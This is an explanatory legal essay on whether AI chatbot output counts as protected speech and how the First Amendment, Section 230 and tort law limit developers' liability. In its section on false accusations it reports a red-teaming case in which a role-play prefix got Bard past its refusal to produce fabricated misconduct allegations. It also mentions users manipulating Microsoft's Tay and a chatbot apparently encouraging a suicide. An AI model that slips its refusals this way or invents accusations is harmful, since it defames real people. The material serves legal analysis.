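# Whether AI model output is protected speech, and how far that limits developers' liability

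## How free-speech law can limit a lawsuit over harmful words

When an AI chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, or gives advice that injures the person who follows it, the injured person can sue the company behind it. In the United States such a suit usually rests on tort law, a body of mostly judge-made state rules that require anyone who wrongfully injures another to pay damages. The defendant may be the developer, which built and trained the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users; one company is often both. Either may argue that the law protects it even if the model's output (the text, images or code it produces in reply to a prompt) was false and did harm. Two possible defenses are the First Amendment to the Constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute under which an online service does not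 count as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone writes for FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group that opposes broad liability for those developers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) focuses on three kinds of legally risky output: defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, and words that lead to someone's death. Judges and legislators developed the rules for all three with newspapers, books and websites in mind.

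### Why a private lawsuit raises a constitutional question

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the prohibition to the states. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these protections can apply to a damages suit between private parties, even when no legislature has banned the speech and no official has censored it. The Court rejected the reasoning of Alabama's highest court, which had treated a libel suit as a private matter outside the amendments' reach.

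In March 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement seeking money for the civil rights movement and Martin Luther King's legal defence. Some of its details were wrong. According to the advertisement, protesting students had sung "My Country, 'Tis of Thee" and the police had arrested King seven times. In fact, the students had sung the national anthem and the police had arrested King four times. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, sued for libel, though the advertisement never named him. A jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for, even though he had not tried to prove that he had lost any money.

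The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that a court exercises the state's power when it applies a state's rule of law to award damages, even if the case is civil or judges made the rule. The justices also worried that fear of such large awards could silence true statements along with false ones. This award was a hundred times the maximum fine under the Sedition Act of 1798, a notorious statute against criticism of the federal government. The name of the claim did not matter either, because libel has no "talismanic immunity" from the Constitution, the Court wrote. By the same logic, a plaintiff whose real complaint is about what somebody said cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling the claim negligence (failure to take reasonable care) or product liability.

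The speaker can still lose when the First Amendment applies. Lawyers separate *coverage*, whether the First Amendment applies to something, from *protection*, whether it defeats the particular law or claim. Much that people do with words is not covered. A judge who enforces a contract or sentences a witness for perjury does not ordinarily ask whether the state has a good enough reason to restrict speech. The First Amendment plainly covered the Times's advertisement, and the dispute was over whether the advertisement lost protection because of its errors.

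Even if a court agrees that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answer, the developer can still lose if the answer falls within an established exception or the state has a strong enough reason to impose liability. If the First Amendment does not cover the answer, ordinary tort law applies without that constitutional limit. Whether output counts as speech can therefore affect the outcome of a lawsuit, and scholars disagree about it.

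### When harmful words lose protection

Defamation is the exception with the most detailed rules. A plaintiff must show a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages the plaintiff's reputation. Under *Sullivan*, a public official who sues over a statement about official conduct must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of spite. Fornieri's commentary on the decision, *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, notes that the same standard applies to public figures. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. In *Sullivan*, the Times had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but this was not enough because Sullivan had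 to show what the people responsible for printing it knew. Because the test depends on a person's state of mind, it is awkward to apply to AI output that no employee read before it reached the user.

Private plaintiffs have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a suit by a lawyer whom a magazine had falsely called a communist, the Supreme Court let states set their own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as they required some fault. States usually require negligence. Private plaintiffs must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or damages without proof of actual loss. *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) dropped that requirement for statements that do not concern a public matter.

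Incitement has a much narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally, set a three-part test: the speaker must direct the words to producing lawless action, that action must be imminent, and the words must be likely to produce it. Printed matter seldom meets all three requirements. After a teenager died imitating a dangerous practice described in *Hustler* magazine, a federal judge in Texas rejected his family's other legal theories but let them pursue incitement. The family won before a jury, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1987.

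Speech integral to criminal conduct is speech used to carry out an offence, such as solicitation, conspiracy or fraud. The usual authority is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which union members picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars. The agreement they wanted would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade, and they were using the picketing to get it. The test is whether the words help carry out a crime, so discussing crime is not enough. Tone contrasts a stranger who explains in general terms how a person might commit a crime with one who coaches a would-be robber through robbing a particular bank. Some hard cases fall between the two. One federal appeals court allowed an aiding-and-abetting suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended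 murderers to use the book.

None of these exceptions fits careless advice that injures the person who takes it, because such advice doesn't attack anyone's reputation, urge imminent crime or help anyone commit a crime. Plaintiffs in these cases have to rely on ordinary tort law, and the outcome depends on how far judges will extend it to cover words.

### The listener's own right

Listeners also have First Amendment rights, which matter when the speaker has none or when it is unclear who the speaker is. The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal statute required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist political propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Supreme Court struck down the statute because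 requiring the card burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights. People would hesitate to ask the government in writing for material it had just condemned. Justice Brennan, concurring, wrote that the government's arguments might have been troublesome if the case had depended on the foreign senders' rights, but the addressees were asserting their own.

This argument appeals to AI developers because a user may have a right to receive an answer even if a model has no right to give one. But in *Lamont* the government interfered with the delivery of mail to willing readers, whereas in a suit over harmful advice the listener is often the plaintiff. A developer that relies on the right to receive is then asserting the rights of its other users, who might lose access to useful answers if the company had to pay damages for harmful ones.

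### Section 230, element by element

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to court decisions that penalized websites for moderating content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that services that had voluntarily removed some offensive posts became liable for the posts they missed, which gave them a reason to remove nothing. The core of Section 230 is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1), in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. A defendant that invokes it must establish three things.

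The defendant must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service". The definition is broad and covers any service or system that gives multiple users access to a computer server, as well as providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

For Section 230 to apply, the claim must also treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of the information. Courts decide this by looking at the duty the defendant allegedly violated, whatever the claim is called. The Ninth Circuit explained that Section 230 bars the claim if the defendant could meet that duty only by monitoring what other people post. In *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the state alleged that Meta designed Instagram's endless scrolling and constant notifications to keep children hooked, and that its executives misled the public about safety. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial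 Court allowed those claims to proceed because they concerned Meta's own conduct and statements, not harm from what users had posted.

Finally, the information must come from "another information content provider". Congress defined that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that more than one party can be responsible for the same content, so a service that helped create a post cannot say that it came from another. According to Mass Law Blog, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok*, treating the platform's algorithmic recommendations as TikTok's own speech and so outside Section 230. On that reasoning, a company that claims speech as its own to win First Amendment protection weakens its case under the statute. Henderson and his co-authors ask how this requirement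 applies to text that a model generates.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects those who supply filtering tools. A service can invoke it when a user sues over a removed post, but it is no defence for harmful material that the service writes itself.

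The value of Section 230 as a defence depends partly on when a company can use it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, reasoning that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit in plain words and had not done so here. A judge may still dismiss a case at the outset, but a company that loses that motion must generally wait until the case ends to appeal. Four months earlier, Massachusetts's high court had allowed an immediate appeal under state rules. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, object to the Ninth Circuit's ruling. They argue that early dismissal is the whole practical value of the statute, because the cost of litigation alone will make websites take down lawful posts. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls the result absurd.

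Congress can rewrite or repeal Section 230, but only a constitutional amendment can change the First Amendment, though the Supreme Court can change how it interprets it. Congress has amended Section 230 twice, most recently in 2018, when it removed the protection for certain sex-trafficking claims. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 bill that would have denied the statute's protection to generative AI altogether. A draft from Senator Warner's office would withdraw it from any service that took payment to make the speech available, or that created or funded any part of the speech. If either became law, a developer would still have whatever defence the Constitution gives it.

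### A mushroom guide, a website and a chatbot

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked, cooked and ate wild mushrooms, relying on descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

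The plaintiffs' boldest theory was strict product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. The judges said that a book's paper and binding may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not, and that liability without fault for ideas "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". The plaintiffs offered to confine the rule to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but the judges doubted that anyone could draw that line. The plaintiffs' better argument was that several courts had already called aeronautical charts products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a technical tool.

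The negligence claim failed because negligence requires a duty of care, and the judges found that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. A duty to print a warning would also have required Putnam to check the text, since it could not otherwise know what to warn about.

The Ninth Circuit was applying California tort law, "guided by the First Amendment", and did not hold that the Constitution forbids a state to impose such a duty. It noted that a publisher can take on the burden voluntarily, as *Good Housekeeping* did when it put its seal on a product it had examined, and that a claim of libel or deliberate misrepresentation might be stronger. Nothing in the opinion excuses the authors. In an earlier case over a manual on making tools, the publisher got out of the suit, but the claim against the author went forward. Still, Bexis (2023), on the Drug and Device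 Law blog, calls *Winter* the most widely followed decision on whether product liability applies to ideas. Reutiman, in a law review note, argues that the tangibility test has outlived its usefulness because so many goods, such as satellite navigation devices, now consist largely of information.

Suppose a stranger had posted the same description on a foraging website. The stranger is an author, so *Winter* does not rule out the claim, but the forager would have to show that someone who offers free advice to the public owes readers a duty of care. Tone argues that courts generally find no such duty without a special relationship, such as a psychiatrist's with a patient. The website has a simpler defence under Section 230, because it runs an interactive computer service, the claim would hold it responsible for publishing the post, and somebody else supplied the words. It keeps that defence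 even if its moderators deleted other bad advice but missed this post. If its staff had added a note saying that experts had confirmed the mushroom was safe, Section 230 would not cover the note, because it would be the site's own content.

Suppose that the forager describes the mushroom to a chatbot and gets the same wrong answer. No person wrote the answer, and nobody at the company saw it. The developer will compare itself to Putnam, and Tone argues that a developer has a stronger position than a newspaper, because an editor can read every sentence before it runs and a developer cannot. But Putnam only distributed a finished book, whereas the developer built the system that composed the answer and could have tested it on mushrooms. The comparison with charts is also hard to settle. A reply about general foraging technique resembles a page of the encyclopedia, while a reply about the specific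 mushroom in the user's hand is more like a reading from an instrument. To use Section 230, the developer would have to name another provider of the information. The candidates are the user who typed the question and the many people whose writing went into the training data, but they may never have said that this mushroom was safe to eat.

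## Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley on liability and Section 230

In a 2023 paper, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley asked which kinds of harmful model output would expose a company to damages in an American court. They took their examples from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately provoke a model into harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem. These examples included false accusations, help with crimes and encouragement to self-harm. They concluded that Section 230 probably does not cover most text that a model generates freely. Whether a developer can say that someone else provided a chatbot's answer depends on how it built the chatbot. But many plaintiffs who get past the statute will still lose, because liability for harmful speech usually depends on what somebody knew or intended.

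### False accusations

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley himself, a law professor at Stanford, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and a model trained to predict plausible words can turn that association into an accusation, with fake quotations and citations. Safety training reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. Google's Bard declined to answer when asked plainly what Henderson was accused of, but adding "Be a great private investigator" before the question led it to produce detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct.

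Defamation requires that a statement be communicated to someone else, which is easy to prove because one user is enough. The developer may argue that its software responded automatically and nobody at the company chose to say anything. Some copyright rulings accept a similar argument and treat the user as the one who acted. Henderson and colleagues expect judges to reject the argument in defamation cases because the company designed the model to answer prompts.

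Whether the output is a statement of fact can depend on the prompt. If a user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed and the chatbot falsely replies that he committed a robbery, the reply is a statement of fact. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the user knows the result is fiction, and only a user who passes it on as true should be liable. A request for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night falls in between.

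A general warning that answers may be wrong protects the developer only if it makes the user disbelieve the accusation. Many users ignore such warnings. In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned a lawyer who had relied on nonexistent cases that ChatGPT supplied. At the time, OpenAI was advertising the app as a source of "Instant Answers". Proving fault is harder for the plaintiff than overcoming the warning.

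### Help with crimes

As an example of speech integral to criminal conduct, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley imagine a user who asks a model for a manual on contract killing, follows it and kills someone. The precedent for human speech is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a publisher was sued for aiding and abetting after a killer used its manual to murder three people. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment would not protect Paladin if the plaintiffs proved that it had published the book for the specific purpose of assisting such crimes. The court also found the instructions too detailed to count as abstract advocacy.

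A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the words helped bring about a crime and that the defendant intended them to, or at least knew that they would. The judges expected few other publishers to admit such an intent, as Paladin had. A company that trains a general-purpose model to refuse requests for help with crimes can show that it meant to avoid giving such help.

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2023 make the plaintiff's task even harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of people attacked by ISIS in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding the group. The companies knew in general that ISIS used their services, but the Court required a closer connection to the attack. In *United States v. Hansen*, a man had taken nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising that adult adoption would make them citizens. The Court upheld the statute against encouraging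 illegal immigration, but only by reading it to cover people who purposefully solicit or assist specific acts they know are illegal. If a chatbot gave immigrants the same bad advice, its developer would probably not be liable unless the developer had intended to mislead them.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that these standards rule out liability in all but the most extreme AI cases. They imagine one such case, in which a company tells its staff to make a model helpful whatever the user wants, and an employee then knowingly trains it to give better criminal advice. Someone who retrains an existing model for a harmful purpose is a more likely defendant.

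### Deaths and injuries

The paper's main example of a possible wrongful-death claim involves a Belgian man who took his own life after talking with a chatbot about climate change for six weeks. According to his widow, the chatbot had encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the planet. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley first ask whether a human would be liable for the same words. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts courts convicted a woman of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by text message to go through with suicide. That crime requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove than purpose. But a family suing for damages must also prove that the words caused the death, and defendants in such cases tend to blame the victim's mental illness. Other courts may not follow *Carter* where the defendant only spoke.

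A plaintiff injured by careless advice has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. *Winter*, the mushroom case, shows how a claim can fail on duty. *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997) is more helpful to plaintiffs. A student assaulted by a school administrator sued the administrator's former employers, who had recommended him in misleadingly positive terms. California's highest court allowed the claim because the misrepresentation created a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. A chatbot's assurance that a poisonous mushroom is edible creates that kind of risk too, and some courts allow negligence claims over false statements of objective, verifiable fact. Henderson and colleagues call the case law mixed.

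Under the paper's analysis, developers are most exposed to negligence claims, because a plaintiff can argue that the company should have taken more care and does not have to prove that anyone there knew about a particular answer.

### Whose knowledge counts?

A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so a court has to consider that of the people who built or deployed it. Every large developer knows that its chatbot sometimes makes false claims about people, but it usually does not know about a specific one, such as the claim that Brian Lee is a robber. Courts applying the actual-malice standard have generally required knowledge or wilful blindness about the particular claim, and copyright law has a similar rule for websites that host infringing material.

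On that approach, a developer that hears about a recurring falsehood and does nothing may be liable, but just knowing that its model makes errors is probably not enough. A public figure would almost never win. A user who repeats the accusation may also avoid liability if they honestly believed it, so a damaging falsehood can spread with nobody legally responsible.

At least one judge has been less receptive to a company's claim that only its software was involved. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), people who had lost money in a stock scam advertised on Facebook sued Meta, which replied that automated tools had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen how suspicious they looked. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, called this "confounding" because Meta had decided to leave the review to software. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements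 to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes his reasoning as superficial because he never explained when a company "knows" what its machines have processed.

Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI, but they reject liability without fault because it could shut down a promising industry. A company would be liable for false output only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk. Those practices might include human feedback during training, a procedure for correcting persistent errors that people report, and tighter limits on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

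Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, reach a similar answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare an AI system to an agent that acts for somebody else and can do harm but cannot intend it. They argue that the law should therefore hold the people and companies behind the system to objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care. Otherwise, a business could lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with software.

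Both proposals conflict with *Sullivan*, because actual malice is a constitutional rule. Only the Supreme Court could decide that the rule does not apply to model output about public figures. The change would be smaller for private plaintiffs, because states may already let them win by proving negligence. An objective standard would mainly establish that they can prove negligence by showing poor design, without showing that the company should have foreseen the particular accusation.

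The choice of standard also affects what developers build. It is easier to train a model to be positive about everyone than to make it accurate. A developer worried about defamation might train for positivity, and its chatbot would then omit true and important facts, such as a sexual predator's record.

### Who provided the words?

The plaintiff first has to get past Section 230. Almost every website shapes what its users post in some way, so the Ninth Circuit asks whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If it did, the court treats it as a developer of the content, as Tushnet's blog explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a site lost protection to the extent that it had framed its own questions to users in legally problematic ways. In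 *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court confirmed that a service keeps its protection if the part that makes the content unlawful came from someone else.

Henderson and colleagues apply this reasoning to different ways of building a model. The easiest case for the developer is a system that only quotes, as Google's search engine does when it answers a question with a passage from a web page. The page's author provided the words, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) another federal appeals court protected Google's automatically generated search snippets for that reason. But selection alone can change what a passage means. Google once answered a search about what to do when someone has a seizure by presenting a website's list of things to avoid as the steps to take. Although every word came from the website, Google's cuts made the text dangerous, so a judge could find a material contribution.

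Many chatbots retrieve web pages, add them to the model's prompt and generate an answer based on them. If a page contains a libel and the summary repeats it accurately, the developer can argue that the page's author supplied everything unlawful. If the summary adds an accusation that appears in none of the pages, the developer has no third party to blame, and a citation can make the accusation more credible. Unsupported additions were common when the paper appeared. One study it cites found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that generative search engines produced. In *Wolf River*, a lawsuit that the Daily Journal describes, a company alleges that Google's AI Overview generated claims about it that appeared nowhere on the internet and cited sources that did not contain them.

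A model that answers without retrieving anything is usually composing new text, and Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 is unlikely to cover it. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, as did the two lawmakers who wrote the statute. Exceptions include output that repeats a passage from the training data word for word or reuses text from the user's prompt. Jess Miers, whose argument the paper discusses, would protect generative AI more broadly because its output derives from other people's writing. But a false accusation can be new even if the model learned every word in it from somebody else. A website that merely hosts another company's model has a stronger defense than the developer, because it can argue that the developer provided the content.

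Training on human feedback complicates the Section 230 analysis. Companies pay contractors to write good answers and rate the model's attempts, which makes the developer look more like a publisher that commissions its own material. Ratings from ordinary users look more like third-party content, but users can corrupt a model, as in 2016 when they manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing hateful posts.

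Feedback may, however, be less likely to count as a material contribution than Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley fear. The test depends on the source of the unlawful part of the content. A contractor who trained a model to avoid accusing people of crimes did not contribute to an accusation that the model generated anyway, but one who rewarded confident answers regardless of their accuracy might have contributed to it.

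### Losing protection by trying to help

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley worry that a developer can lose Section 230 protection by making its product safer. A system that copies a web page encouraging suicide may be protected, because someone else wrote the page. If the developer trains the system to rewrite such material, the new text is the developer's own, and some of it may still be harmful because no training method works every time. They see this as a return of the penalty on moderation that Congress passed Section 230 to remove. Copying more of a source may strengthen a developer's Section 230 defence but weaken its claim to fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying without permission.

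Improving an ordinary chatbot carries less legal risk for its developer than improving a search tool. If Section 230 never covered freely generated text, the developer loses no protection by improving the chatbot. The remaining risk is that records of safety work can show that the developer knew about a particular kind of harm. In a negligence case, though, the same records can show that the developer took reasonable care.

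The paper's remedy draws on subsection (c)(2), which protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. Unlike the main provision, it applies no matter who created the material. The authors infer that a developer that would not otherwise be liable for a system's design should not become liable because it tried in good faith to remove false speech.

This works best for a system that filters. Suppose a developer trains a quoting system to leave out passages that encourage suicide, and one gets through. If a family sues over that passage, its claim concerns what the system displayed, so the text of Section 230(c)(2) does not directly cover it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's principle would still help the developer, because the family could not argue that filtering made the developer the passage's author.

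If the system replaces the passage with dangerous advice of its own, subsection (c)(2) does not apply, because it does not cover what a service writes itself. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley accept that judges would probably not protect every generative model, especially one trained on messages that the company had written itself. Even the filtering case is disputed, since Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh read "otherwise objectionable" as covering only kinds of speech that the law could regulate on electronic media. Henderson and colleagues reply that defamation is one of those kinds.

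The remedy is therefore more persuasive as a rule about evidence than as a new immunity. A judge could refuse to treat safety work as proof of authorship or guilty knowledge and still hold the developer responsible for its model's output.

### Section 230 and AI since 2023

Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Character.AI had not raised Section 230 as a defence in a suit over its chatbots and harm to a minor, according to a researcher who worked on the case against the company.

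Meta did raise Section 230 as a defense in *Bouck*, and Judge Seeborg rejected it in March 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for advertisers, to generate some of the false text and images. An advertiser could enter a promise of huge returns and receive a set of advertisements with new wording. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced this wording "without the inspiration from the scammers", but still regarded it as Meta's creation. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model generates. That reading would support the 2023 paper's view of free generation, but *Bouck* is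 one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, where he had to assume that the allegations were true.

The judge still dismissed the *Bouck* case in June, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with the sale of securities. To defeat Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that the false statements were partly Meta's own, and that argument brought their claims under the statute. Another judge on the court dismissed two similar cases in July. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* warns that a platform whose AI writes the advertisements could face federal securities-fraud claims instead, but a post on Eric Goldman's blog expresses doubt that such claims would succeed.

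Disputes over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raise the question of authorship more starkly. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230. In July, xAI itself sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate such material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI benefits if the user is treated as the creator, but under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the company can also be a creator even when it acts on a user's request. A Munich court took a similar view of a search product in 2026, ruling that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content.

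Congress has not settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in June 2023, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. When the Ninth Circuit listed Section 230's exceptions in August 2026, it included federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking, but not generative AI. Henderson and colleagues oppose excluding all generative AI from Section 230, partly because no safety technique removes all risk and broad liability might make models impossible to offer. They also oppose blanket immunity, and want judges to examine how each system works.

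That examination has become more expensive for defendants since *California v. Meta*, the August 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that wants to appeal before a case ends must show, among other things, that the disputed issue is completely separate from the merits. The court held that a Section 230 defence fails this requirement because a judge has to study each claim to see whether it concerns third-party content. The Tenth Circuit also refused to allow such appeals in 2016. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, but the judge in the Meta litigation had refused Meta's request.

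Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit said in *Roommates.com* that close cases should be resolved in the website's favour, to spare it "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that smaller services without Meta's money will face the same costs. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the court nonetheless upheld the dismissal of a claim by a Canadian news site whose Facebook account Meta had cancelled. A developer whose system only quoted a web page might win as quickly. But if the answer mixed retrieved text with new text, the judge might need to see the source pages, the training methods and the instructions to contractors before deciding who provided what. The developer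 would have to pay for that inquiry even if Section 230 turned out to protect it from liability.

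## Arguments for and against treating model output as protected speech

A developer that cannot rely on Section 230 may still argue that the First Amendment bars the claim. It must then show whose rights the lawsuit would burden, because a model has none of its own under current law. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) proposes three possible holders of those rights: the company that shapes the model, the user who reads its answers, and the user who writes with its help. The paper treats the reader's right as the strongest basis for protection and the company's right as a hard question.

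### The company that shapes the model

Volokh and his co-authors compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company chooses training data and uses human feedback to encourage some answers over others, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets procedures for them. The comparison works best when a small team writes down principles for a model to follow, because the output may then express the team's own views. But they admit that this reasoning may protect too much, since a company also influences what it says by firing people, and nobody thinks every dismissal is protected speech.

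Barthold (2026) is more confident in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Texas and Florida laws limiting how large social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. Barthold argues that selecting training data and setting guardrails are also editorial choices.

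Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms. She wrote that if a platform's staff decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision. She was less sure about a platform that tells a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model work out which posts those are, because it is unclear whether any human has made an expressive choice. She had similar doubts about a feed that just shows users whatever an algorithm predicts they will like. She left these questions open, concluding that "the way platforms use this sort of technology might have constitutional significance" (quoted in *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy, 2025).

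No other justice joined Barrett's opinion. The case was about posts that people had written, so even a firm answer would not have settled the status of text that a model composes. Barthold argues that requiring human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable.

The fullest reply to the newspaper comparison is *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) by Peter Salib, a law professor who wants legislatures to be able to stop models from helping people make weapons or attack computer systems. Salib argues that AI companies are not trying to communicate anything in particular. He contrasts ChatGPT with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border official in a totalitarian state. The game's designer had a view of such states and made the game's events convey it, whereas OpenAI wanted a system that could discuss anything. For example, GPT-4 can describe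 the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers probably have no message to convey about it.

Salib argues that neither safety training nor incorporation makes a model's output its developer's speech. A developer that trains a model to be safe is like a mother who teaches her child to be kind. If the child then declares love for Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not declared her own. Incorporation makes no difference because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking through the model, the company isn't either.

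Salib's argument is less convincing when a developer has chosen how its model answers a particular question, for example by training it not to endorse political candidates. But a developer sued over a harmful answer usually says it tried to prevent such answers. Claiming the answer as its own editorial judgment would then be awkward and could help the plaintiff prove fault.

### Words that nobody chose

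Dan Burk, another law professor, argues in *Asemic Defamation, or, The Death of the AI Speaker* that model output is meaningless. "Asemic" writing looks like text but has no meaning. According to Volokh and colleagues, Burk compares output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, which people may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. They reply that companies design models to produce content that people understand. That distinguishes output from clouds, but it doesn't identify anyone who meant a particular sentence. Burk's comparison could also hurt plaintiffs, because a defamation claim requires a false statement of fact, and meaningless output wouldn't state any facts.

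Austin and Levy, two California lawyers, argue that words are speech only if the speaker knows for certain what the words are at the moment of speaking. They say courts never had to state this requirement because all earlier speech met it.

They illustrate the rule with three imaginary social networks. The first programmer hates vegetables and writes code that blocks any post containing the word "eggplant". The second wants only pictures of plums, so she writes code that publishes any image at least 70% purple. Such an image has a 78% chance of showing a plum, so the occasional eggplant gets through. Both feeds count as the programmer's speech because she wrote the rule and knows the computer will follow it.

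The third programmer trains a machine-learning model to recognize plums, and it is right 88% of the time. Its rules come from gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The programmer did not write those rules and cannot fully explain them, so she cannot know what the feed will contain. Austin and Levy conclude that the feed is not her speech or anyone else's, and that the First Amendment does not cover it. A chatbot's developer likewise cannot know which sentences its model will produce.

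This test gives a definite answer to the question Barrett left open, but it has odd results. It constitutionally protects the less accurate plum filter but not the better one. It may also exclude some art. In John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951), performers turn the dials of twelve radios, and neither they nor the composer can know what the audience will hear. Austin and Levy could answer that Cage wrote the instructions himself, as the second programmer did. But a chatbot's developers could make the same argument about the training procedure they wrote. The theory depends on distinguishing rules that a person wrote from rules that a person's procedure produced, and judges may not think the Constitution makes that distinction.

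### The user who writes with the tool

People use chatbots to draft text, fill gaps in it and do research for it. Volokh and his co-authors compare this to filming the police, which several federal appeals courts protect because it makes later speech possible, even though a camera does not speak. On this view, a chatbot deserves the same full protection as the internet or a printing press.

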